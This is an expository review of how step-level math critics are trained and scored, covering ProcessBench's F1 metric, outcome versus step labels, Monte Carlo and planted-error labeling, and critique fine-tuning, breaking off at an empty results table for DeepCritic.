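# Training step-level math critics with reinforcement learning on final-answer labels

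## Math critics, outcome labels and how critics are scored

A math critic is a language model that reads a math problem and a worked solution, then writes an assessment of the solution, usually step by step, ending in a verdict on whether the solution is right. The solution normally comes from another language model, the solver. A good critic can pick the best of many sampled solutions, or show the solver where it went wrong so that it can try again.

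Training a critic requires solutions that have already been judged. Expert judgments of single steps are expensive, but a program can easily check a final answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Researchers have therefore begun to train critics by reinforcement learning, rewarding any verdict that agrees with this check. Some report that these critics also get better at finding the faulty step, even though the training labels don't identify it. The main questions are how this can happen and how reliable these reports are.

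### A wrong solution and its critique

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, print a typical case. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote five steps, shortened here and numbered from 0:

- Step 0: Cosine has a period of 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any whole number k.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
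- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: So n = 28.

The right answer is 152, and the mistake is in step 2. A good critique would look something like this:

| Step | Comment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The period is 360°, as stated. | right |
| 1 | The subtraction is correct and the period permits it. | right |
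| 2 | The graph is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The formula in this step changes the sign: cos 208° is negative and cos(−28°) is positive. | wrong |

First-error index: 2. Verdict: wrong.

The critique stops before step 3 because people can reasonably disagree about whether that step is wrong. Step 3 correctly equates cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but it relies on a false earlier result. Zheng and colleagues avoid the dispute by scoring only the earliest error. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the same convention into the critic's output. The critic comments on each step in turn and labels it, stopping at the first wrong step and giving its number, or giving −1 if every step passes. That number also shows whether the critic judged the whole solution correct.

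*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a critic that reasons first, then labels every step, and then labels the final answer separately. A step that relies on an earlier wrong step also counts as wrong. If a solution contains a flaw that doesn't change the final answer, the critic should label the flawed step "wrong" and the answer "right".

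In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three models to write in shorter formats. The first wrote only the verdict, the second wrote step labels and then the verdict, and the third also gave a reason for each step label.

### Outcome labels and step labels

An outcome label marks a whole solution as right or wrong, based on whether its final answer matches the reference answer. In the cosine problem, the two answers are 28 and 152, so the label is "wrong". A step label marks a single step as right or wrong, and there is no similar shortcut for producing it.

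In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected step labels by hand for solutions to grade-school math problems. They gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Every step before the mistake counts as right, and the mistaken step and all later ones count as wrong. After dropping about a fifth of the data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

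*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, the largest set of human step labels, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators labeled each step "positive", "negative" or "neutral", using "neutral" for steps that are valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They too stopped labeling at the first negative step.

Step labels cost more than outcome labels, but they add no information for a fully correct solution, because both kinds of label amount to "every step is fine". For an incorrect solution, the outcome label establishes that there is a mistake somewhere, and the step labels add where it is. Lightman and colleagues point out that this difference grows with difficulty. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so one more "wrong" label carries little information, and a model trained on such labels has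 to infer which part of the solution is wrong.

Outcome labels also contain errors of their own. Some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and the answer check passes them.

### Models that score steps

Much of the literature calls any model that scores each step of a solution a process reward model (PRM). A model that scores only the outcome is an outcome reward model. PRMs come in two main kinds.

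A discriminative PRM outputs only numbers. It is a language model trained on step labels to give each step a score between 0 and 1, usually with a small classifier in place of the part that chooses the next word. A single score for the whole solution has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so ten steps at 0.9 each come to about 0.35. The first-error index is the first step whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

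A critic that labels each step is a generative PRM, which writes out its reasoning before it gives each label as a word. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the model checks the claim that cutting a small cube out of the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. Its written reasoning is that three outer faces disappear and three new inner ones appear, and it marks the step correct. The probability the model gives to the word "correct" can also serve as a numerical score. According to the paper, a discriminative PRM spends a fixed amount of computation on each solution and offers little to inspect, whereas a generative one can reason for longer and produces reasoning that people can read.

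*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a category of implicit PRMs, which derive step scores from weaker signals such as outcome labels, without step labels.

Generative critics have an advantage over discriminative PRMs in reinforcement learning because they can write many different critiques of the same solution, and training can then favour the better ones. A discriminative PRM always returns the same scores for a given solution.

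### Why anyone wants a critic

Researchers train math critics partly to build better solvers and partly for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Checking is already difficult when researchers build test sets in mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and asked them only to find mistakes in finished solutions. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers eventually gave them the reference solutions.

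An answer check does part of this task, but it filters out only solutions with wrong final answers. Uesato and colleagues were more concerned about the errors that remain after such a filter, for instance when a student reads a bad explanation of a correct result. The check also needs a reference answer. Lightman and colleagues remark that most problems in MATH, the collection of competition problems they used, have easily checked answers, but they do not expect this to last in more complex domains. A critic trained on answer checks would be most valuable where no answer check exists, so it matters whether it has learned to judge reasoning or only to predict the result of the check.

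### From answer-trained verifiers to reasoning critics

This line of work began with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that outputs the probability that a solution is right, on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, labelled by final answer alone. Verifiers much smaller than the solver still worked well, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the solution thoroughly. A year later Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and step labels on the same problems. They found that the predictions of reward models trained only on outcome labels agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels, but warned that this might be peculiar to the dataset. In 2023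 Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and far more human labels, and their process reward model (PRM) clearly beat the outcome reward model at picking correct solutions. In 2025 researchers began using reinforcement learning to train critics that reason in text. Yang and colleagues rewarded theirs for naming the right first-error index, which still requires step labels, either from people or from an automatic estimate. By 2026 Fan and colleagues had dropped that requirement and rewarded only the verdict.

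### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts, so training a critic this way requires good example critiques. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the critiques the model writes.

For the cosine solution, the critic writes, say, eight critiques, which differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. Suppose five conclude that the solution is wrong and three that it is right. The outcome label is "wrong", so the five score 1 and the three score 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the five critiques more probable and the three less so. GRPO, the method that both Yang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues use, compares each score with the average of its group. The program repeats this process for thousands of solutions.

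Suppose that four of the five successful critiques blamed step 2 and the fifth blamed step 1, which is correct. All five receive the same reward. Fan and colleagues' method also assigns credit equally to every word of a critique, including the comments and step labels, so training makes the mistaken complaint about step 1 more probable along with the correct verdict. If step judgments still improve, it must be because sound checking leads to correct verdicts more often than unsound checking does.

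### ProcessBench and its F1 score

To find out whether a critic locates errors, one needs solutions in which experts have already located them. ProcessBench has become the usual test. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets and collected solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Some of these models break their text into many tiny paragraphs and others into a few huge ones, so the researchers had another model redraw the step boundaries. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three experts then looked for the earliest error in each solution; if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same result. About 30% of the solutions dropped out, mostly because no three experts agreed. What remained was 3,400 cases:

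| Subset | Level | Erroneous | Correct | Erroneous cases where the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 | 66.7% |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 47.8% |

The experts counted invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as errors, as well as calculation mistakes. The solutions they labeled erroneous therefore include 521 whose final answer is correct.

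The critic reads the problem and the numbered steps and must return the first-error index, or −1 if it finds no error. Its accuracy is measured separately on erroneous solutions, where it must give the exact index, and on correct solutions, where it must give −1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b) for accuracies a and b. A critic with 60% on erroneous solutions and 90% on correct ones gets 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72, a little under the ordinary average of 75.

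The reason for this choice is that F1 is low when a critic does badly on either correct or erroneous solutions. A critic that always answers "no error" is right about every correct solution and no erroneous one, so its F1 is 0, even though it would be right on 48% of the GSM8K cases. Some real models behave almost this way. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as a critic, scored 100% on the correct GSM8K solutions and 7.7% on the erroneous ones, for an F1 of 14.3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It reported errors in almost every solution and accepted only 6.2% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 10.9.

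The exact-index rule makes F1 a stricter test than verdict accuracy. A critic could give the right verdict on all 3,400 cases and still score 0 by naming the wrong step every time. F1 is therefore a suitable measure for critics trained only on verdicts. However, it hides whether a critic does better on correct or flawed solutions, since accuracies of 90% and 60% give an F1 of 72 in either order. Most papers use the plain average over the four subsets as their headline figure, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

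A gap of a few points between scores from different papers may come from the set-up and have nothing to do with the critics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has no critic training, averages 61.2 in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation. The four subset scores that Yang and colleagues report for the same model average 52.4. Zheng and colleagues scored a vote over eight attempts, while Yang and colleagues scored a single attempt and used a somewhat different prompt. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could by itself move F1 by 3 to 4 points on the two hardest subsets.

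The reference labels are also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labeled error locations are probably wrong, especially on the Olympiad problems, and that they may have removed the hardest cases by discarding disputed solutions.

### PRM800K and MR-GSM8K as test sets

One of two older collections often used alongside ProcessBench is the held-out part of PRM800K. Yang and colleagues use 2,664 solutions from it, of which 2,078 are incorrect and 586 correct. The imbalance arose because Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators wrong-answer solutions that their best PRM at the time had rated highly, which also makes the cases difficult. But Zheng and colleagues note that these solutions stop at the first wrong step, unlike solutions in ordinary use. A critic might therefore learn to blame the last step of any solution that seems unfinished.

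The other is MR-GSM8K (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, 1,428 of them correct. Some of the problems come unchanged from GSM8K, some ask for a solution in code, and some are reversed, giving the answer and hiding one of the inputs. Yang and colleagues use only the solutions to the unchanged problems, 693 correct and 725 incorrect, and score critics on them with F1, as in ProcessBench.

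Zeng and colleagues' score combines the quality of the verdicts, the share of incorrect solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and, unlike F1, the share in which it also explains the error correctly. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted without examples, found the first wrong step in 48.8% of the incorrect solutions and also explained the error correctly in 46.3%. The gap was wider for the much smaller Phi-3-Mini, at 32.9% and 18.0%, so its explanation was wrong in nearly half of the cases where it found the right step. ProcessBench would have counted those cases as correct.

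## Where the training labels come from

To train a critic on outcome labels, researchers need problems with reference answers, several solutions to each problem, and a program that compares the final answers, so nobody has to read the solutions. Step labels can also be produced automatically, either by sampling many continuations of an unfinished solution or by planting errors in correct ones. These step labels cost far less than labels from experts, but they contain more errors, and the errors follow patterns that a critic can learn.

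### From a problem collection to labeled solutions

For *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) started from NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection of about 900,000 math problems, and kept about 120,000. They used a program to remove exact duplicates and then near-duplicates. They also removed unsolvable problems, proofs and multiple-choice questions, which they identified with a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A proof has no final answer to compare, and a solver can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing.

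A small reasoning model then attempted each remaining problem eight times, and the researchers discarded every problem it solved every time or never. A problem that the model solves with probability p passes this filter with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.9 and 8% for p = 0.99, so the filter removes most very easy problems and, by symmetry, most very hard ones.

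Tang and colleagues then sampled eight solutions to each remaining problem from the solver whose work the critic would judge. They again dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, removed unfinished solutions, and kept at most one right and one wrong solution per problem.

In an unfiltered sample, most solutions to hard problems are wrong and most solutions to easy ones are right, so a critic could often guess the label from the problem alone. Pairing one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem prevents this. It also removes the advantage of always giving the more common verdict, which critics can learn to do when the data are unbalanced. The disadvantage is that the training mix no longer resembles the solver's real output, since a problem that the solver gets right seven times in eight contributes the same pair as one that it gets right once in eight.

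All of this relies on the reference answers being correct. When Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) added machine-written problems to their training set in *SCAN*, a study of automatic step labels, their PRM became much worse. They suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the check rejects correct solutions and accepts any that reach the same wrong answer.

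### When the checker rejects a right answer

The check can fail even when the reference answer is good. Most pipelines use a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer from the solution, standardizes the notation and tests whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. The checker may not treat "x > 3" and "(3, ∞)" as equivalent, even though they describe the same set.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, is mistaken when it marks an answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected 226,000 solutions that gave an answer in the required format. Two language models then judged these answers again. The two models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models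 on only one. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation. For problems from one source, CN_K12, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

The solver wrote about a million solutions, so the checker's 87,000 mistaken rejections are only roughly a tenth of the solver's right answers. They make up such a large share of the "wrong" labels because the solver was usually right. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 100 solutions yield 55 "wrong" labels, of which 5 (9%) are mistaken. If the solver is right 90% of the time, they yield 19 "wrong" labels, of which 9 (47%) are mistaken. The "wrong" labels are therefore least reliable on easy problems.

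Balancing makes the problem worse for a critic because it raises the share of "wrong" labels to half. At Xu and colleagues' rate, a balanced set of 1,000 solutions would include about 190 correct ones labeled "wrong". A critic that judged every final answer perfectly would agree with only 81% of the labels. Training that rewards agreement would push this critic to report nonexistent errors in correct solutions, or perhaps to treat an answer written in words as a sign of error.

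The rate in an actual critic's training set may well be lower. If the checker cannot match a reference answer to any solution, it marks every attempt wrong and the difficulty filter drops the problem. The filter therefore also discards problems the solver can solve. When Xu and colleagues trained solvers on hard problems, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on half the problems early in training, while language-model judges did so on 35%.

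Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare answers. The training program runs it only on answers that the rule-based checker has rejected, which adds about 6% overhead to training. TinyV can therefore correct the checker when it rejects a right answer, but not when it accepts a wrong one. Xu and colleagues used TinyV to train solvers, which raised average accuracy by nearly three points, but they did not train critics with it.

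### Monte Carlo step labels

Monte Carlo step labels estimate where a solution went wrong. To score a step, a program cuts the solution off after it and gives the problem and the steps so far to a language model, called the completer, which finishes the solution several times. The program checks the final answers and scores the step by the share that are correct. It repeats this for the other steps.

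Yang and colleagues used this method for the version of DeepCritic whose reinforcement learning stage used no human labels. In a solution with a wrong final answer, they labeled a step as the first error if no continuation from that step or any later one succeeded, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step did. They discarded the solution if no step met these conditions. They labeled a solution with a right final answer "no error" only if more than half of the continuations from every intermediate step succeeded.

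Ding and colleagues describe a looser rule that counts a step as right if at least one continuation from it succeeds. The first error is then the first step from which no continuation succeeds.

The cosine solution, in which step 2 got a sign wrong, shows how these rules behave. The table gives invented results for five completers, each of which finishes the solution eight times from each step:

| Completer | Successes after steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Looser rule | Yang and colleagues' rule |
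|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the steps it is given | 8, 7, 0, 0, 0 | error at 2 | error at 2 |
| Sometimes notices the wrong sign | 8, 8, 3, 0, 0 | error at 3 | discard |
| Often notices the wrong sign | 8, 8, 5, 0, 0 | error at 3 | error at 3 |
| Poor at trigonometry | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | error at 1 | discard |
| Slightly better at trigonometry | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | error at 1 | error at 1 |

Only the first completer gives the right label. Yang and colleagues' rule discards two of the four bad labels and keeps the other two. A completer that is better at mathematics does not necessarily give better labels. The third completer is the only one that usually detects the mistake, and that is why it puts the label in the wrong place.

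### Recovery is not validity

The score after step t estimates how likely this particular completer is to reach the right answer from there, whether or not step t is valid. A strong completer may recover from an invalid step, and a weak one may fail to finish from a valid step. If the success rate is 10% in both cases, sampling more continuations won't show which step is invalid.

Small samples add chance errors to the labels. If each continuation has a 10% chance of succeeding, all eight fail 43% of the time, so the label under the looser rule is close to random.

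Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with the experts' labels in ProcessBench, using four open models as completers and eight continuations per step. They defined a completer's self-confidence on a problem as its success rate over 16 attempts from scratch. Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen completer, labels that came too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, as one would expect if it was repairing the mistakes. With a Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly. On problems with high self-confidence, misplaced labels were more often late than early, and small placement errors were more common than large ones.

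By their count, 51.8% of the labels were wrong when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the completer, and 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was. The method also takes a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, whereas an outcome label needs a single comparison.

### How SCAN reduces the errors and the cost

SCAN (Self-Denoising Monte Carlo Annotation) uses a model's self-confidence to decide which labels to trust. Ding and colleagues had a small model write 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, and estimated its self-confidence on each problem from those solutions. They kept only the problems where self-confidence was high. They accepted solutions with the right answer as fully correct and ran Monte Carlo continuations only on those with a wrong answer. They checked each wrong-answer solution from the first step onward, stopping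 at the first step with no successful continuation.

The label may still come slightly after the actual error, so Ding and colleagues give the two steps before the apparent error a soft training target of c/s, capped at 1, where c is the share of successful continuations from the step and s is the self-confidence. Earlier steps get a target of 1, and the apparent error gets 0.

Suppose the second completer in the table solves the cosine problem from scratch 75% of the time, so s = 0.75. The apparent error is at step 3, but the true error is at step 2. Step 1 has a success rate of 1, and 1/0.75 is above the cap, so its target is 1. Step 2 has a success rate of 3/8, so its target is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. The looser rule would have labeled step 2 correct. Dividing by s also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable, since a weak completer succeeds less often from any step, correct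 or not.

On ProcessBench, SCAN lowered the share of wrong labels from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model. Much of this improvement presumably comes from discarding problems that are hard for the completer, which are the ones for which researchers most need step labels. The savings in compute are clearer. Ding and colleagues produced 197,000 labeled solutions in 374.5 GPU hours, about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. They estimate that their method, with a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters, uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labeling.

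SCAN assumes that every step of an accepted right-answer solution is correct, so it misses errors inside such solutions, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues run continuations on right-answer solutions, but this reveals a flaw only if the flaw makes the completer fail.

### Planting errors on purpose

Inserting an error deliberately is another way to know where it is. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to insert errors into correct steps and another to detect them. The first model, called the "sneaky generator," receives a problem, the beginning of a correct solution and its latest step. It picks one of five types of error and rewrites the step to contain it. In one example, it takes a step that correctly converts a binary number to 1121 in base 4 and changes the result to 11121.

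A rewritten step is not necessarily wrong, so Chen and colleagues have the model that wrote the original solution finish it several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. They keep the pair only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the rewritten step do. Most attempts to plant an error fail this kind of test. The first generator succeeded 21.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and after two rounds of training the rate was 33.6%.

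The critic then judges single steps, some correct and some containing an error introduced by the generator, and earns +1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns +1 only if its error both makes the solver fail and goes undetected by the critic, which favors subtle errors. Over two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on steps taken from ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues measured this accuracy on equal numbers of correct and erroneous steps, and the critic only had to judge the last step shown, so it is not an F1 score.

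The researchers reached 77.7% by producing the second round of data with the improved generator and the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time. When they used the improved critic instead, the generator fooled it only 13.2% of the time, and the resulting critic's score fell to 72.0%.

Planting an error establishes its location more reliably than searching for one, because the original step is known to work and only that step has changed. But the test keeps only errors from which the solver never recovered, so the data lacks mistakes that a solver can repair and flaws that leave the answer unchanged. A model choosing from five error types also may not make the mistakes that solvers make on their own. The method still depends on some human labels. Chen and colleagues built the first generator from pairs of right and wrong steps in PRM800K and used the dataset's labels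 to select about 21,800 critiques for the first critic.

### Human labels and their substitutes

| Source | Main cost | Usual kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | expert time | disagreement, especially on Olympiad problems |
| Outcome labels | sampling solutions, then one comparison each | right answers marked wrong; flawed reasoning passed as right |
| Monte Carlo step labels | about 80 continuations for ten steps | errors placed too early on hard problems and too late on easy ones |
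| SCAN | 374.5 GPU hours for 197,000 solutions | fewer misplaced errors, but few hard problems |
| Planted errors | continuations from two versions of each step, most of them discarded | artificial mistakes, all of them fatal to the solution |

Human labels are still the standard, though comparisons with them are confounded. Yang and colleagues trained the same critic once on 40,700 human-labeled solutions from PRM800K and once on 14,200 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. Its average F1 over the four ProcessBench subsets was 66.3 with the human labels and 61.9 with the Monte Carlo labels. The human-labeled set was nearly three times as large, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to label quality.

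Ding and colleagues report the opposite result for PRMs built on the same family of 7B models. The PRM trained on SCAN's 197,000 solutions had an average F1 of 59.1, against 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. But the advantage comes from the easier subsets. On OlympiadBench, the PRM800K model leads by 50.7 to 45.9, and it accepts 87.3% of the correct solutions, while the SCAN model accepts only 47.8%. Both training sets use MATH problems, so harder training problems alone don't explain the difference.

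Monte Carlo labels do not seem to consistently teach a model to mistake difficulty for error. An older PRM in the same comparison, trained on Monte Carlo labels from the Math-Shepherd project, accepts 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and finds only 7.4% of the errors. The bias seems to depend on the completer, the labeling rule and the choice of problems, which makes it difficult to predict for a new dataset.

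Fan and colleagues, who rewarded only the verdict, took 3,200 solutions from SCAN's published dataset and used only the outcome labels. Their critic was therefore not trained on the misplaced error labels, but its training data kept SCAN's bias toward problems that the solver usually gets right. On those problems, a faulty checker does the most harm to the "wrong" labels. The harm is probably limited here, because most MATH problems have answers that a program can check easily.

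## Critique fine-tuning and distillation from stronger models

Labels mark solutions or steps as right or wrong, but they don't give a model critiques to imitate. Researchers usually get critiques from a stronger language model, the teacher. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's critique when given a problem and a solution.

Researchers train models on critiques from stronger models for two purposes. They use critique fine-tuning (CFT) to train a better solver, which then solves new problems directly without being asked for critiques. They use distillation for critics to train a better judge of solutions, often as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Getting better at solving problems doesn't guarantee that a model gets better at judging solutions, or the reverse.

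### Critiques as training data for solvers

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) uses 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of it is mathematics. Many of the answers are wrong, because language models extracted and rewrote them without any check. GPT-4o briefly explained whether each answer was right, without seeing a reference answer, and ended with a verdict. In one example, the answer claims that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o pointed out that meiosis does this, approved the rest, and gave the verdict "wrong".

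The researchers trained three base models on these critiques. For comparison, they trained the same models by ordinary SFT on three sets of 50,000 answers: the original ones, ones that GPT-4o had judged right, and ones that GPT-4o had written itself. The table gives average accuracy over six math tests:

| Base model | Untrained | Original answers | Answers judged right | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques (CFT) |
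|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

CFT beats the best SFT result by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper summarizes as 4 to 10. The most informative comparison is with SFT on GPT-4o's own answers, because both students then learn from the same teacher. Longer training texts don't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2 when Wang, Yue and Chen used only critiques about as long as ordinary answers.

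The averages are somewhat noisy. One of the six tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.6 points to the average. The researchers also used MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test problems, to choose which version of each model to report.

They then varied the teacher, the solutions being critiqued and the dataset, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the average from 57.1 to 52.0, still slightly above the result for GPT-4o's answers. Critiques of the student's own solutions worked almost as well as critiques of the WebInstruct answers, at 55.1. Surprisingly, WebInstruct gave the worst result of three datasets with ordinary SFT (35.1, against 37.5 for MetaMathQA and 47.3 for NuminaMath) but the best with critiques (57.1, against 53.3 and 53.2). A plausible reason is that WebInstruct's wrong answers are bad examples to copy but give the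 teacher something to correct.

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cut the training set to a single problem. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions to it, and seven commercial models critiqued all 100. Removing faulty critiques and the longest and shortest ones left 600. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them took 5 GPU hours and raised its average over six tests from 27.3 to 42.2. Reinforcement learning on one problem reached 40.2 but took more than 120 GPU hours, and SFT on 600 correct solutions to one problem lowered the average to 22.9.

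Critiques of a single problem can't teach a model much new mathematics, so they presumably draw out abilities it already had. Part of the gain also comes from how the untrained model was measured. Another group scored it at 32.2 in a stricter evaluation, which reduces the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 4.2 points.

### Better solvers are not always better critics

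Wang, Yue and Chen also tried letting their CFT model check its own work. In one version, it critiqued each solution in a separate step and tried again, up to eight times, if it found a fault. This lowered its accuracy on MATH from 78.8% to 77.9% at the same sampling temperature. On a problem about how many pairs someone can make from four bowls and four glasses, the model approved a solution that gave 1 as the answer and rejected one that gave the correct answer, 16.

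Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used the published CFT model as a critic of other models. A solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the final answer was chosen by a vote that gave more weight to solutions the critic approved. For two solvers of different sizes, this gave 55.6% and 61.7% accuracy. Plain voting without a critic gave 55.7% and 61.8%, so the critic's judgments did not improve accuracy.

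A follow-up tested both abilities in the same model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length before it answers. They trained one copy on critiques that the model had written of its own solutions, and another on data from its much larger relative DeepSeek-R1. In the self-critique version, they kept a critique only if it arrived at the right answer. They then measured how well each copy solved AIME 2024 problems, and how well it corrected another model's answers to them, of which 23.3% were right to begin with:

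| Training data | Problems solved directly | Right answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 20.0% |
| Its own critiques | 60.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 40.0% |

The stronger teacher made no difference to single-attempt solving but produced a better critic, although the 6.7-point gap is only two problems. The second column also measures solving as well as judging, because the critic supplied the corrected answer itself.

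When Wang, Song and colleagues trained the same model on GPT-4o's short WebInstruct critiques, its solving score fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. The original recipe can therefore harm a model that has already learned to reason at length, as many recent models have. Researchers still use the recipe for comparison. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adapts CFT to training agents, with GPT-6 Luna as the teacher and a 4B model as the student.

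A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the solver. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems wrote critiques for one that solved 71.7%. The stronger model's score rose to 75.0%, a gain of two problems out of 60.

### How DeepCritic makes its training critiques

Yang, Chen and colleagues wanted longer and more searching critiques for DeepCritic. They had noticed that a model asked to critique a whole solution at once tends to restate each step and approve it. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, therefore worked on one step at a time, using human-labeled solutions from PRM800K:

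1. The teacher reads the problem and the whole solution, then critiques one step and labels it.
2. It reads its first critique and writes a second, which either tests the step by another method or looks for faults in the first critique. It does this 16 times, and the researchers pick at random one attempt whose label matches the human one.
3. The researchers discard the solution unless they have a matching second critique for every step up to the first error.
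4. The teacher merges the two critiques of each step into one text, adding pauses and reflective phrases so that it reads as a single train of thought.

The researchers joined the step critiques, added the first-error index, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 of these texts.

The second critique matters most for wrong steps. In the final data, the teacher's first critique had approved 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 738 of the 23,706 right ones (3%). In those cases the merged text corrects the first verdict, which gives the student examples of self-correction.

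Because each critique stops at the first wrong step, the 4,100 wrong steps also show that roughly nine in ten solutions contain an error. Before training, the 7B model was biased toward accepting solutions. On PRM800K, it accepted 81.7% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 15.2% of the wrong ones. Some of its improvement may come simply from reporting errors more often.

Longer critiques can still be wrong. In the DeepCritic paper's opening example, x is the smallest of four consecutive positive even integers whose sum, 4x + 12, is a perfect square y². A step in the solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model repeats the claim and approves it. The fully trained DeepCritic writes several paragraphs and rejects it on the grounds that y only has to be even. The claim is true, though Yang, Chen and colleagues present the rejection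 as the better critique. Since x is even, write x = 2m. Then y² = 4(2m + 3), so y is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The critic checked that x was a whole number but not that it was even.

### What each stage of DeepCritic adds

After SFT, Yang, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two separate versions of the critic. The scores below are average F1 over six test sets: MR-GSM8K, PRM800K and the four subsets of ProcessBench.

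| Critic | Average F1 | Gain over the preceding stage |
|---|---|---|
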